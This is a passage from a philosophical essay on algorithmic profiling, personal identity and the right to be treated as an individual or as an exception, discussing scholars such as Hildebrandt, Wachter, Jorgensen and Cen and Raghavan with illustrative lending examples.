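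Gingerich distinguishes being inspired, as a writer is by a novelist she admires, from following a script, as she does if she writes exactly as her teacher tells her to. A list of suggestions that the viewer can ignore looks more like inspiration. A feed that starts the next clip by itself, and that the company tunes on her past reactions to keep her watching for another half hour, is closer to the neuroscientists' case, although it only makes her more likely to stay. Shopkeepers also arrange their windows to draw people in, but everyone in the street sees the same display.

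A recommender system usually takes away little spontaneous freedom. Gingerich holds that this freedom comes in degrees and matters more when more of a person's life is open, and one evening's viewing is a small part of a life. There is more reason to worry if similar systems also choose someone's news, music and dates. Recommendations can also add to spontaneous freedom. Gingerich doesn't count habit as spontaneous freedom either, so an odd suggestion might give a viewer who has watched the same sitcom every night for a year her first spontaneous evening in months.

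### Feeling free while being predictable

In *Autonomy by Algorithm?*, Auer finds it paradoxical that people believe they are fully autonomous while algorithms can predict how they use their autonomy. She thinks people willingly hand over their data because they want to take part in digital life, and that they come to consume freedom as a product and so unlearn how to use it.

There is less of a paradox here than she suggests, because feeling free and being predictable are compatible. Mill describes the feeling of moral freedom as the sense that we could change our habits if we wanted to. He holds that circumstances form our characters, but he counts our own desire to change among those circumstances. Predicting that a smoker will light up after lunch doesn't affect the smoker's power to change the habit. The feeling can be mistaken, though. Mill adds that people who have tried to change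 and failed are to that extent not free. So we need to check whether a person's habits would change if the person wanted them to.

In Auer's example, companies estimate a customer's lifetime value, which is how much that customer will be worth to them over a whole life, and give better service to those with higher scores. A customer could once win over a shopkeeper by getting to know them, but a score that depends on gender, race and where someone lives is much harder to influence. The customer may feel perfectly free while she shops, and she may be right about what she buys, but she can't do anything about how long the company keeps her on hold.

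### Which reading survives

Given these arguments, the consent reading of the claim is the weakest of the four as a claim about freedom, because it would require the brother to ask permission before expecting his sister to visit their mother. People may have other reasons, such as privacy, to control who makes inferences about them. Garnett's argument does justify one restriction of this sort, on records of what a particular person can't resist, because such records give a company power over that person even before it uses them.

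Gingerich gives the open-options reading some support, but mostly as a reason to want services that leave people room to explore. There can't be a duty to keep every option open, because a lender that could never refuse anyone would soon run out of money. The exception reading is about whether a forecast fits the person, so it doesn't cover someone whose forecast fits perfectly but who complains that nobody gave her a chance to change. That complaint has to rest on fairness.

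The last-word reading is the most defensible, though in a narrower form than Véliz's argument suggests. People may make forecasts about each other and act on them. But those who control something important, alone or together, shouldn't let a forecast close it off unless the person can still realistically do something that would change the result. A score built on her race and gender fails this test, even if the company listens to her politely. The chance may cost her money or carry some risk for her. A bank could ask for a guarantor, or start her on a £500 loan and review her case after a year. If she then misses the payments, the bank can refuse the larger loan without disrespecting her.

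## Whether a profile can capture who someone is

A bank can give an applicant a fair chance to change its decision and still describe her in a way she rejects. Suppose its records show four late payments, two overdrafts and a new address every year. She might accept that the records are accurate and still feel that the bank doesn't know who she is. The bank could reply that it only needs to know whether she will repay. Critics who use identity to defend the claim to be treated as unpredictable therefore have to explain what the profile leaves out, and why that should matter if the forecast is good.

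### The recorded self and the one who interprets it

Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels, starts from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's distinction between two sides of identity. *Idem*, Latin for "the same", covers what lets others recognise someone as the same person over time, such as a face, a job or a habit of paying late. *Ipse*, "self", is the first-person point of view from which that person makes sense of these facts. The terms describe two ways of looking at one identity, not two parts of a person.

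A profile contains only idem. Hildebrandt uses a distinction from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead to explain why adding data doesn't help. When a man thinks about himself, Mead calls the self he is thinking about the "me" and the self doing the thinking the "I". If the man tries to think about the "I", he only gets another "me". Suppose he reads his old diaries and concludes that he was a coward at 20. The diaries describe the coward but not the man now judging him, who may take a kinder view next year.

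Both sides of identity depend on how other people address us. We form an idea of ourselves by imagining how we look to others, and Mead compares this to baseball, in which each player needs a feel for what all the others expect of her and of each other. Everyday life involves many such games at once, with vague rules that keep changing. A new employee wonders how her manager expects her to behave in a meeting, while he wonders what she thinks he expects. Sociologists call this mutual guessing double contingency, and Hildebrandt thinks it is the main reason a self can't be computed. A computer can process a record of the meeting, but the record describes the employee in the third person, which is not how she experiences her own life.

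What others call us influences how we see ourselves but does not determine it, partly because ordinary language is ambiguous enough for us to dispute the description. For example, a woman whose colleague calls her stubborn can reply that she is persistent.

One objection is that people were labelling each other long before computers. Parents decide early which child is the clever one, and teachers write reports. Hildebrandt can accept this, since on her account nobody would have a self without such labels. But a child usually hears what her family and teachers think of her, and they often disagree. Her maths teacher may find her lazy while her football coach finds her tireless, and she has to work out what to make of both. She can't do this with a score she never sees, especially if many companies buy the same one.

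This is a difference of degree. A whole village can think badly of someone without ever telling her. An AI assistant that keeps its notes about a user in plain sentences, on a page she can edit, lets her dispute them much as she could dispute a remark. Hildebrandt's argument is therefore much stronger against hidden profiles that are widely shared than against profiling in general.

### One life, several profiles

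Hildebrandt uses "incomputable" to mean that a person's life can be turned into data in several ways, each of which would produce a different identity. She denies that we have "a tiny incomputable essence" surrounded by parts that a computer could calculate.

For example, a profile depends on how far back its data goes. *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts* (Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues, 2022) describes how profiling systems often use a sliding window, which drops older data as new records arrive. If a man ran marathons for years and then spent eight months nursing his dying father, a six-month window would profile him as a carer who searches for hospices at night, while a five-year window would profile him as a runner who has had a quiet spell. Both profiles are accurate, and the company chooses between them when it sets the window.

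Hildebrandt argues that we develop agency by having to find our way among several possible identities. The man has to work out for himself whether he is still a runner. If every service he uses treats him as a carer, he sees fewer running shoes and has fewer occasions to ask himself that question. This harms him even if the profile is accurate, because the harm comes from services rearranging his surroundings to fit it. She fears that, in the long run, people may adapt to this kind of feedback until their inner lives shrink. She proposes "agonistic machine learning", which would require organisations to try out rival ways of modelling the same person.

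But almost anything can be modelled in several ways. An engineer can describe a river by its flow, its fish or its risk of flooding, and nobody thinks that choosing one of these wrongs the river. Having several possible descriptions matters in the runner's case because he, unlike a river, can adopt one and live by it. Her argument therefore depends mainly on the first-person side of identity. Having several possible profiles also doesn't make them equally good. If the man owes £4,000, a lender has good reason to prefer a profile that includes the debt.

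Hildebrandt also draws on Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who wrote *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt used "natality" for the fact that every birth brings a newcomer into the world who can begin something. She distinguished action, which starts something new, from behaviour, which follows a pattern. In her view the new always happens "against the overwhelming odds of statistical laws", and because people can act, "the unexpected can be expected" from them. Delacroix and Veale draw on her idea that action reveals who someone is, and that the person acting can't foresee what it will reveal or how others will tell the story. A shop assistant who has followed orders for 20 years might walk out over a colleague's dismissal and find herself leading a strike. She may discover that she is brave, and the local paper may call her a troublemaker.

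People are still predictable on most days. A model that always expects the shop assistant to turn up for work would have been right several thousand times and wrong once, though that one mistake would be about a day she talks about for the rest of her life. A forecast that gives her a 0.1% chance of walking out is also compatible with her being able to do it. Arendt's point is an objection to people who treat that chance as zero, for example by denying her whatever she would need to surprise them.

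### Optimisation as "social cruelty"

Delacroix and Veale make the stronger claim that if companies keep adjusting our surroundings to fit our profiles without our noticing, they may eventually damage our sense of self badly enough for this to count as "social cruelty". The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni uses this term in *Humanity without Dignity* (2017) for the wrong that he thinks slavery, genocide, torture and rape have in common. He defines it as the wrongful and unauthorised use of someone's vulnerability to attack or destroy their capacity to develop and maintain an integral sense of self.

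Delacroix and Veale describe the sense of self as a movement back and forth between how events and other people define us and how we define ourselves by what we make of them. A grave illness can interrupt this movement, because the patient may no longer know how to go on, given who she used to be. A slave-owner interrupts it by shutting out whatever the enslaved person is trying to be. They see a similarity in a company that can read a customer and predict what she will do next without any contribution from her.

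Delacroix and Veale worry most about technology that detects emotions. Suppose a father is about to lose his temper with his children. His house detects this from his voice and pulse, dims the lights and starts a cartoon in the next room. Everyone has a pleasant evening, but he loses the chance to notice that his anger doesn't fit the kind of parent he wants to be, and he might have learned something from that. They also mention an Amazon patent, in the news in 2018, for a voice assistant that notices when a user sounds ill or upset. A drawing in the patent shows it offering a woman a recipe for chicken soup. Companies patent many things they never build, so the patent is evidence of interest in the technology, not of its use.

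The father's partner might have taken the children to the park for the same reason, and we would call that tact. Losing one chance to reflect does him no harm. We could say his sense of self had suffered only if he had lost most of these chances, over years and without knowing it. Delacroix and Veale present this as an extreme possibility, not as something that has happened.

The comparison with slavery and genocide fails for another reason. A slave-owner prevents the enslaved person from living as the person he is trying to be, whereas the company merely doesn't need to ask its customers about themselves. A radiographer doesn't need the patient's opinion to see that her wrist is broken, and that takes nothing away from her. Someone profiled by a streaming service can still change her job, her religion or her mind. Sangiovanni writes that people singled out for genocide can no longer appear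 in public without fear, and nothing in an ordinary customer's life resembles this.

Galeotti (2018), in *How We Are Morally Equal*, explains that on Sangiovanni's theory social cruelty also consists in a demeaning attitude, as well as in the injury. A company that wants to sell a woman trainers doesn't usually look down on her. But Galeotti adds that an act can express contempt through its social meaning, whatever the agent intended. If a bank's software sent everyone from a poor estate to a separate queue marked "low value", for example, the bank would be demeaning them even if nobody there had meant to. Recommending another detective series doesn't express contempt.

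In a review of Sangiovanni's *Humanity Without Dignity*, published under the same title, Karp (2018) writes that bureaucracies are not always cruel but "sometimes they are simply cold". Most profiling is also better described as cold than cruel. When a clerk uses someone's documents to decide whether she gets health care, the process ignores much of what makes her human. It also puts her on an equal footing with everyone else, because she no longer needs the favour of a prince or an employer. Defenders of credit scores can likewise argue that borrowers no longer depend on a bank manager who lends to his golf partners.

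However, a clerk with a form sees much less than a company with a profile. The idea of opacity respect is relevant here. Delacroix and Veale take it from Sangiovanni, who took it from Carter's *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). Carter argued that respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and attending only to their outward features as agents. Galeotti explains that, for Carter, people's abilities differ, so anyone who wants to treat them as equals must stop measuring once they have passed a minimum. Sangiovanni's reason is that keeping our distance protects other people's control over how they present themselves. For Delacroix and Veale, this distance preserves a gap between the self we show and the self we conceal.

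The clerk leaves that gap alone, because the applicant knows what is on the form, but a company that guesses her mood from her voice intrudes on it. Profiling can therefore be as impersonal as a bureaucracy and much more intrusive, and this part of Delacroix and Veale's case is persuasive without any comparison to slavery. *Two concerns about the rejection of social cruelty* (2020) suggests that Sangiovanni's theory may miss some wrongs, and intrusive profiling could be one of them.

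People don't always want distance, though. A blind man may be delighted that his phone adapts to how he likes things read out to him. Delacroix and Veale accept that personalisation is essential to making technology accessible and saves people mental effort. Sangiovanni's version of opacity respect allows this if he has authorised the access.

### The statistical individual

Philosophers have long asked what makes someone the same person throughout their life. In *Artificial intelligence and identity*, Bjerring and Busch (2024) compare philosophers' answers with how machine learning represents people. On the biological view, you are the same person as the child in an old photograph because you are the same living organism. On the psychological view, you are the same person because an unbroken chain of memories, beliefs and desires connects you to that child. If surgeons moved a murderer's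 brain into an innocent woman, most people would say that the murderer had woken up in her body.

The narrative view holds that people make their actions and experiences into one life by telling a story that connects them. Suppose a camera films Peter pocketing an apple. He may have stolen it, thought the apples were free, or taken it to feed his starving children. Which description fits best depends on the rest of his story.

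A machine learning system represents a person only by her features and her similarity to other people. Bjerring and Busch call the result the statistical individual. It consists of the properties that place her in a group and those the system infers from her membership of that group. The procedure does not require her past and future to belong to a single organism, mind or story.

In one example, a man applies for a loan after years of overdrafts and overdue bills. The profiling system treats his past as a sign that he will default. He sees it as the time when he learned about money through hard experience, much as a former addict might see her years of addiction as having made her who she is.

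His version may be true, but a man who had learned nothing would say the same. Stories have to fit the facts and what other people will accept. Bjerring and Busch point out that nobody can keep up a story in which he is an all-powerful god, because other people don't stop their cars when he wants them to. The lender can likewise check the applicant's story against his payment record. If he missed a payment last month, he probably hasn't learned his lesson. If he last missed one three years ago, the lender could include the dates in its model, and his score would improve for much the same reason that his story is believable. His story and his score will still differ where the change is recent or has left no trace in the data.

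Bjerring and Busch then look at which properties such systems use. ASTA, a Danish tool no longer in use, estimated how likely unemployed people were to stay out of work for a long time. Its roughly 50 inputs included whether the person accepted text messages from the job centre, the average time of day of their meetings there and the longitude of their home. Lenders have also begun to use phone data. Researchers have found that people who charge their phones for longer tend to be more conscientious, a trait that other studies have linked indirectly to better credit scores.

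Bjerring and Busch call such properties "non-self-relatable." As a rough test, a property is non-self-relatable if the person would leave it out of the relevant chapter of her autobiography. Hardly anyone, for example, would mention a phone charger in the chapter on money.

Hardly anyone would include a cholesterol reading in an account of who they are, yet doctors are right to use it. A property can be good evidence about someone without being part of who she thinks she is. A profile need not be meant to capture a self, and even critics of profiling can accept this. Engelmann and colleagues say they don't equate a user's profile with the person's identity. They object that a platform fixes one interpretation of someone who can't see, understand or contest it. A lender also takes ordinary personal identity for granted. When it predicts a default, it means that the applicant herself, not a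 statistical individual, will fail to pay, and it will send the reminders to her.

One point about the reasons for a decision still stands. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of her debts, she can see why they matter, and she can pay them off. If it refuses her because of how she charges her phone, she won't recognise herself in the reason, and, as Bjerring and Busch suggest, she may feel no responsibility for the person the bank thinks she is. If she found out, she could improve her score by leaving the phone plugged in overnight, without becoming any more reliable. So the last-word reading, on which something the applicant does now must be able to change the decision, should also require that she could see that action as relevant.

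### "Better than they know themselves"

Some people in the technology industry think profiles already capture who we are, or soon will. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that Google would know its users better than their partners do: "Better, perhaps, than even yourself". Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, collects many versions of this slogan and argues that it reflects a misunderstanding of what it means to know a person.

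Razinsky's argument starts from the special relation that people have to themselves. Things happen *to* us and matter to us, and we keep reinterpreting them. An algorithm can record what a woman did at a party, but not what the party meant to her on the way home. Razinsky holds that this reinterpretation partly makes us who we are, so an observer who leaves it out has a different kind of knowledge from our self-knowledge, not a better version of it.

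Razinsky tests this on a story told by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who realised at 21 that he was gay. Harari wonders whether an algorithm that tracked his eye movements on a beach could have known it when he was 14. Razinsky argues that the algorithm would have found something, but not what Harari later came to know, because working it out, with whatever struggle or relief this brought, was part of what being gay was for him.

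This is partly right. When Harari was 14, nobody could have known what being gay would mean in his life, because he hadn't decided any of it yet. But the attraction was presumably there, or he would have had nothing to realise, and a camera might well have detected it. Harari worries that others could use such knowledge to manipulate someone who doesn't have it yet, and that worry applies whether or not the knowledge is deep.

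Razinsky also argues that people know themselves badly, and that the particular way each of us fails is part of who we are. A man may be a narcissist precisely so that he never has to feel how worthless he thinks he is, so he has to remain unaware of that belief. In *Total Recall* (2009), Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell proposed that people record everything they see, hear and do to create a digital memory without gaps or distortions. Razinsky replies that such an archive would leave out the person, because what someone notices, exaggerates and forgets makes her memories her own.

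But an observer can know about a person's blind spots without sharing them. In another of Razinsky's examples, a woman's friends know that she has outbursts of rage and that she hardly acknowledges them, so in this respect they know her better than she knows herself. A good biographer knows the same kind of thing about a subject. Self-deception is therefore one more thing that others can find out about a person. The argument works against the view that a complete log of someone's life would be the person, but a profile can still be right about things that she gets wrong about herself.

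Razinsky grants that algorithms can sometimes detect an illness before the patient knows about it. A phone's count of the hours its owner spent on it yesterday is also more reliable than the owner's guess. The slogan is often true about particular facts, but it is false as a general ranking, because a log of someone's life and her own understanding of it can't be ranked on a single scale.

These facts can help people know themselves. Suppose software detects that nearly all the messages the angry woman later regrets are ones she sent after eleven at night. If it shows her this pattern, she might decide that she is short of sleep or drinking too much. If it silently holds back her late messages until morning, she has fewer quarrels but learns nothing about herself. Both uses rely on the same inference, but only the silent one fits Delacroix and Veale's worry.

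### What users say about their profiles

Engelmann and colleagues point out that users who are shown their profiles might take the platform's description of them as objective and start to adopt it. This disclosure could then reduce the autonomy it was supposed to give them.

They draw on philosophical theories of what it takes to form an idea of oneself, and find two common requirements, which they call justification and control. People must be able to give reasons for how they see themselves and have some power over it. Harry Frankfurt, for example, held that people have desires about their own desires. A woman may want to watch video clips until one in the morning and wish that she didn't want to. Her clicks record the first desire, but a profile made up of clicks won't show that she wishes she didn't have it.

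Engelmann and colleagues surveyed 368 American social media users in July and August 2021 to find out whether users want justification for, and control over, what platforms conclude about them. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants all read the same scenario about a platform that uses their posts, contacts, location and clicks to draw conclusions about their interests, politics, religion and personality. The platform stores the conclusions in a "user data profile" and makes money from personalised adverts. The participants then rated a series of statements on a seven-point scale. Because everyone read the same text, the study is a survey of opinions rather than an experiment that compares groups.

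| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The platform's algorithms can judge me accurately in general | 78.2% |
| They can accurately reflect who I am | 51.1% |
| My profile would tell an accurate story of my life since I joined | 37.9% |
| The platform should collect as much data as possible to make my profile accurate | 17.9% |
| I want access to my profile | 96.6% |
| The platform should let me correct errors | 90.2% |
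| I would be motivated to change wrong conclusions | 60.2% |
| I would compare my profile with the person I think I am | 84.1% |
| Seeing my profile would make me re-evaluate how I see myself | 21.5% |

The participants seem to have drawn a line similar to the philosophers'. About 90% thought the platform could infer their interests and 80% their politics, but only about a third thought it could distinguish who they are in private from who they are in company. Opacity respect protects roughly this gap between the private and the public self.

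Respondents clearly wanted justification, in the sense of seeing and understanding what the platform had concluded, but their wish for control was weaker. Nine in ten wanted to be able to correct mistakes, but only six in ten expected to do so, and 38% thought maintaining the profile would be too tedious. This is understandable, since a wrong guess about someone's hobbies does little harm. The survey didn't ask about profiles that decide loans or jobs, which more people would presumably make the effort to correct.

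The figure of 21.5% is harder to interpret. Engelmann and colleagues wonder whether people overestimate how well they can resist a platform's description of them. A survey can't show whether they do, because the participants were imagining a profile and predicting their reactions to it. Their other answers give some reason for doubt. Only 17.3% said seeing the profile would make them reconsider their interests, yet 41.1% said they would look through it for ideas when they wanted a new interest.

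## Judging a person by the group they resemble

A user who recognises herself in her profile may still object that the platform produced it largely by comparing her with other people. People who miss out on a job or a loan in this way often say that the decision-maker should have treated them as individuals, but nobody can judge a person without generalising.

Kohl uses this point in *The Pixelated Person* to defend profiling, although she criticises the practice in the same chapter. She takes much of the defence from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Travellers choose airlines by their safety records, and employers assume that students with good grades will do good work. Some of those students will disappoint, and some with poor grades would have done excellent work. Schauer accepts such errors because judging every case on its own details is often worse, since it gives decision-makers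 more chances to make mistakes and to treat similar people differently.

Judging people only on their own records doesn't avoid generalising either. Kohl points out that it assumes they will go on behaving as they have, which leaves them little room to change. A record also means nothing until it is compared with other people's. Four late payments in a year are a bad sign only if borrowers with four late payments tend to default. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, argues similarly that "Don't judge me by my group" leads to "Don't judge me by my past", and that neither can be a strict rule of fairness.

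Computers can also generalise less crudely than people do. Hinsch imagines a neighbourhood where many borrowers default, though self-employed women there may default far less often. He holds that a sound estimate must use the most specific group for which there is evidence. A model with enough data could pick out these women, whereas a bank manager who knew only the neighbourhood's reputation might turn them all away.

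Kohl also sees moral advantages in generalising. Everyone is judged by the same standard, and people who know the standard can respond to it, as a student does by working for better grades. These advantages depend on the standard being simple, so a profile with hundreds of variables largely loses them. A finer profile may misjudge fewer people, but those it does misjudge will find it harder to see what went wrong or do anything about it. Kohl defends only generalisations that are based on sound evidence and don't target groups with a long history of disadvantage. She also objects that companies have far more power to profile their customers than customers have to profile them.

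### What the right could protect

A right to be treated as an individual can't forbid generalising. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, the philosopher Erin Beeghly concludes that the complaint of not being treated as an individual can play only a limited part in explaining why stereotyping is wrong. The right therefore needs a narrower meaning.

Jorgensen examines the right to be treated as an individual in criminal law. She denies that this right is about personalised decisions, because statistical tools can fit a sentence to a defendant more closely than broad sentencing categories do. She thinks the problem is that these tools respond to what other people have done. In one American case, a court found that Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin on eight trips, and estimated the total as eight times the amount he was carrying when caught. An appeal court wanted more specific evidence.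 Prosecutors then offered statistics on other smugglers caught at the same airport, but the appeal court sent the case back again because the figures described drug trafficking generally rather than Shonubi's own conduct.

Jorgensen concludes that the right protects people's claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Other people's crimes are no reason to impose extra burdens on someone who resembles them. She therefore sets three conditions on any variable that police or courts use to make predictions. People must be able to control it and know roughly how it affects the prediction. If it still imposes burdens they can't avoid, those who bear them must gain more from its use than they lose. Police couldn't justify searching the residents of one estate more often just by pointing to lower crime across the city.

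Some people who know what counts against them will try to game it. Jorgensen replies that gaming is a problem only if the variable is loosely connected to what it stands for and people can easily change it without changing what matters. Admission to American law schools depends partly on the LSAT, a test of reasoning, so applicants practise reasoning to raise their scores and become better candidates. A borrower who knows that late payments count against her will try to pay on time, which is what the lender wants. The reply works less well for fraud, because if a bank publishes the size of payment that triggers a check, thieves will spend slightly less each time.

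Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, thinks Jorgensen concedes too much. She adopts the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's view that treating people as individuals means seeing their past choices as their own and recognising that they can choose differently in future. She concludes that police and courts shouldn't use predictions about individuals to justify punishment or policing, though algorithms might help governments to find the causes of crime. She also doubts that what people control is as clear as Jorgensen's condition requires. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, uses defendants' answers to questions about their associates and how often they feel discouraged. These answers can depend on things outside a person's control. For example, someone who grew up in an area with a lot of crime is more likely to have friends with arrest records.

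Sabera's ban doesn't carry over to lending, because punishment must be justified by guilt, while a lender can refuse a loan without accusing anyone. Eidelson's account also allows statistics about people's choices, as long as they leave room for new choices. Sabera's doubt about control still applies, since people often pay late because they earn little. But a lender that ignored every fact that stems from someone's circumstances would have almost nothing to base a decision on. It's more workable to treat control as a matter of degree and ask whether this borrower could realistically improve her position within, say, a year.

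Jorgensen's conditions also need adjusting outside criminal law. She says that the content of the right, as she interprets it, is specific to criminal law, although the underlying interest may extend to other dealings between people. A lender could disclose the variables it uses and choose ones that borrowers can influence, but it could hardly promise that the people it refuses will gain more from the policy than they lose.

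### Artificial immutability

The variables in a modern profile often fail Jorgensen's first two conditions together. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) gives examples. Some lenders have considered how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters on forms. Job applicants who used the Chrome browser did better than those who used the browser that came with their computer. Dutch insurers charged more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A. Discrimination law protects people grouped in these ways only if the group is a proxy for one the law already protects.

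Wachter argues that categories such as "fast scroller" can work like traits a person can't change. People can scroll more slowly, but an applicant who doesn't know that her scrolling matters has no more control over the result than over her age. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and traces it to five features of profiling systems. Disclosure would help with some of these features more than others.

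| Source | What the person faces | Would disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | She can't find out what group she is in or what defines it | Yes |
| Vagueness | A bank tells her that online behaviour counts, but not which behaviour is good | Yes, if the bank gives details |
| Instability | The system changes its criteria as it learns | Only until the next change |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | The system records things she can't control or doesn't notice, such as eye movements in a video interview | Very little |
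| Lack of a social concept | The system groups her by patterns of pixels or clicks that have no ordinary name | Very little |

Disclosure could also make some variables useless. If employers announced that they preferred Chrome users, applicants would all switch to Chrome, and employers could no longer use browser choice to distinguish between them. An organisation that relies on such a variable therefore has a reason to keep it secret, while a lender that relies on repayment records has much less reason to.

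Wachter accepts some uses of unchangeable traits, such as choosing basketball players for their height or requiring pilots to be able to see. Using a changeable trait can also be wrong, because a company shouldn't expect people to give up their religion, or perhaps even their dog, to get a better price. She proposes that criteria for important decisions should be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and connected to the decision by evidence or at least by intuition. An organisation should have to explain in advance why its data are acceptable and relevant, and show that its methods are reliable.

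These are good tests, but they can conflict. A lender that kept its criteria stable for ten years would help borrowers to plan, but it would misjudge more of them as the economy changed. Artificial immutability therefore seems a better reason to demand a justification for using a category than to forbid the category outright. The concept also leaves out some of the people with the best grounds for complaint, because a lender could use only clear, relevant criteria that borrowers control and still be wrong about some borrowers.

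### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan start from these people. They propose a duty to check for exceptions, which the exception reading adopts, because rules go wrong for several reasons. The rule may be too simple for the pattern it is meant to capture. The data may include too few people like the person being judged, describe a different time or country, or leave out what sets her apart. For example, a computer science department that selects applicants by degree subject and grades will miss a history graduate who has since worked for years as a programmer. Who ends up as an exception is partly luck, because equally accurate models can disagree about the same person.

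Human judges make mistakes too, but they tend to make different ones, so a CV that puts off one manager may appeal to another. Employers who use the same screening software lose that variety.

Cen and Raghavan ask decision-makers to consider how much relevant information about the person a rule takes into account (individualization), how much doubt remains about its prediction (uncertainty), and what the decision could do to the person (harm). The greater the possible harm, the more the rule must reflect the person's circumstances and the more certain its prediction must be. When the risk of harm is high, the decision-maker should start by presuming that the person is an exception to the rule.

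More information doesn't always bring more certainty. Cen and Raghavan distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something one could find out, from aleatoric uncertainty, which no information available today can remove. A forecaster can better predict tomorrow's temperature by checking today's, but can't fully predict tomorrow's wind. Extra detail can even make a prediction worse. Suppose a medical tool compares each patient with past patients of the same age, height and weight. If it must also match height and weight in every earlier year, it may find hardly any past patients on which to base a prediction.

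In their most extreme example, someone must decide whether to lock up a newborn for life because she might commit murder one day. Even if the decision-maker knew everything anyone could know about a baby, too much would depend on what hadn't happened yet. They also imagine sentencing people by coin toss to show why a correct decision can still breach the duty, since a coin toss is a wrong way to decide a sentence even when it gives the right answer.

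### A film suggestion and a loan

Suppose a rule for suggesting films is right for 95% of 100,000 people. The 5,000 it misjudges see something they don't want and scroll past it, losing about seven hours in total at five seconds each. An employee who spent one minute checking each of the 100,000 suggestions would need nearly 1,700 hours, and the service doesn't owe its viewers that. It could add a working "not interested" button, so that the same people don't get bad suggestions every night.

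Now suppose the rule decides loans, and 90,000 of the 100,000 applicants would repay. Here is one way it could be right 95% of the time.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender approves | 87,500 | 2,500 | 90,000 |
| Lender refuses | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

The rule is still wrong about 5,000 people, but a quarter of the applicants it refuses would have repaid. That fraction matters far more to someone who has just been refused than the 95%, which mostly reflects how many applicants were easy to approve.

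The refusal may leave her without the car she needs for work, so the lender owes her a careful check of its decision. It should ask whether the rule leaves out something relevant, for example that her late payments all came from a few months when her employer paid wages late. It should also ask how much evidence there is about people like her, since an estimate based on 20,000 similar borrowers deserves more trust than one based on 12. A check won't find all 2,500 mistakes, because some of these people would have repaid only thanks to a job they will get next spring, which the lender can't know about today.

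The presumption that she is an exception can't mean that the lender must approve her whenever doubt remains. If the lender gains £1,000 on each repaid loan and loses £5,000 on each default, as in the earlier example, lending to all 10,000 people it had refused would gain £2.5 million on repaid loans and lose £37.5 million on defaults. The presumption suits a judge, who can release a defendant when in doubt, better than it suits a lender. The lender owes her a proper check, even if it then refuses her.

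### What checking costs

A lender can limit the cost of checks by checking only the applicants it refuses. At £40 each, checks on all 100,000 applicants would cost £4 million, while checks on only the refusals would cost £400,000. Suppose the checks find half of the 2,500 refused applicants who would have repaid, and the lender makes another £1.25 million. If its staff also approve 100 people who go on to default, it loses £500,000 on them and ends up £350,000 better off after paying for the checks. If they approve 200 such people, it ends up £150,000 worse off. These invented figures show that some checking may be in a lender's own interest, depending heavily on how good its staff are at spotting exceptions.

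Philosophers disagree about how much a decision-maker owes a person when checking whether a profile fits them would cost more than it gains. Wachter cites Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that accurate information takes time and money, and that the expense isn't justified even if some people are treated worse than they deserve. Hinsch is more demanding. He draws on Aristotle's idea of equity, which means making exceptions where a generally good rule gives the wrong result. He thinks it is unfair to act on a profile if we know, or could easily find out, that it is wrong about this person. Cen and Raghavan suggest that an organisation facing a complaint could defend itself by showing that a different decision would have taken significant resources. The person could then propose a better option that takes fewer resources.

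The defence that an individual check costs too much needs a limit. A £40 check costs little relative to a £10,000 loan but a fifth of the value of a £200 one, and the person borrowing £200 may need it to pay the rent. If courts judged the cost only against the size of the loan, lenders would owe the least care to their poorest customers. Courts should also weigh the cost against the harm to the applicant.

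Checking also takes more data about the person, such as whether she fell behind because of an illness or a divorce. The lender could let her choose what to disclose, which would be less intrusive than searching her records. But if most applicants with a good explanation volunteer it, staff may assume that those who say nothing don't have one. The lender can tell staff not to hold silence against anyone, which protects her privacy but doesn't get her the loan.

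Schauer's point about discretion applies here too. Staff may be readier to believe applicants who talk like them or who can write a persuasive letter, so a right to a human decision doesn't guarantee an unbiased one. Hinsch thinks that programmed rules are, in principle, easier to monitor than human intuition. This suggests keeping the rule and watching the exceptions closely. Staff should record their reason each time they overrule it, and the lender should compare how often they do so for different groups. If a good reason keeps recurring, such as an employer that pays late, the lender can build it into the rule, so that everyone in that position benefits without having to ask.

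### Likeness and human rights

Applicants can ask for a check only if they suspect that something has gone wrong. Teo (2025), in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, argues that grouping people by likeness makes such problems harder to detect and conflicts with how international human rights law understands people.

Teo thinks critics often read human rights law too narrowly, as assuming a separate, self-sufficient individual who wants to be left alone. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes rights to marry and to join a trade union, which make sense only for people who live among others. The European Court of Human Rights has held that private life includes developing one's identity and forming relationships. So human rights law protects a distinct individual who becomes herself partly through other people and has an active say in how that happens.

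Teo argues that personalisation doesn't suit such a person, even though it often connects her with people like her. The system determines whom she is like, for purposes she didn't choose, and may put her in a different group tomorrow without telling her. Social influence isn't enough unless people take part in it, since a government that brainwashed its citizens would also be influencing them socially. Like Hildebrandt, Teo therefore thinks that this kind of grouping limits people's ability to change, and that accuracy doesn't excuse it.

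Teo's argument seems too strong as a general claim. A woman who joins a running club because an app suggested it may make friends she would never have met otherwise. The argument is more convincing when a person can't ignore the grouping, as with a credit category.

Her point about comparison is harder to answer. To show discrimination, a person usually needs to show that somebody in a similar position did better. A woman who suspects that her employer underpays her can ask a male colleague what he earns. But if a platform removes her post, she may be unable to tell whether it removed the same post from other accounts, because each user sees a different selection of posts. Likewise, none of the 10,000 people refused in the loan example could tell from their own letter that a quarter of the refusals were mistakes. Even the lender couldn't count the mistakes without lending to some of the people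 it had turned down.

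## How well individuals can be predicted

Researchers can measure a model's mistakes more easily than a lender can, because they can hide known outcomes from the model and compare its predictions with them. Their results matter to the claim to be treated as unpredictable because critics of profiling often support that claim by arguing that forecasts about individuals are poor.

### Groups and their members

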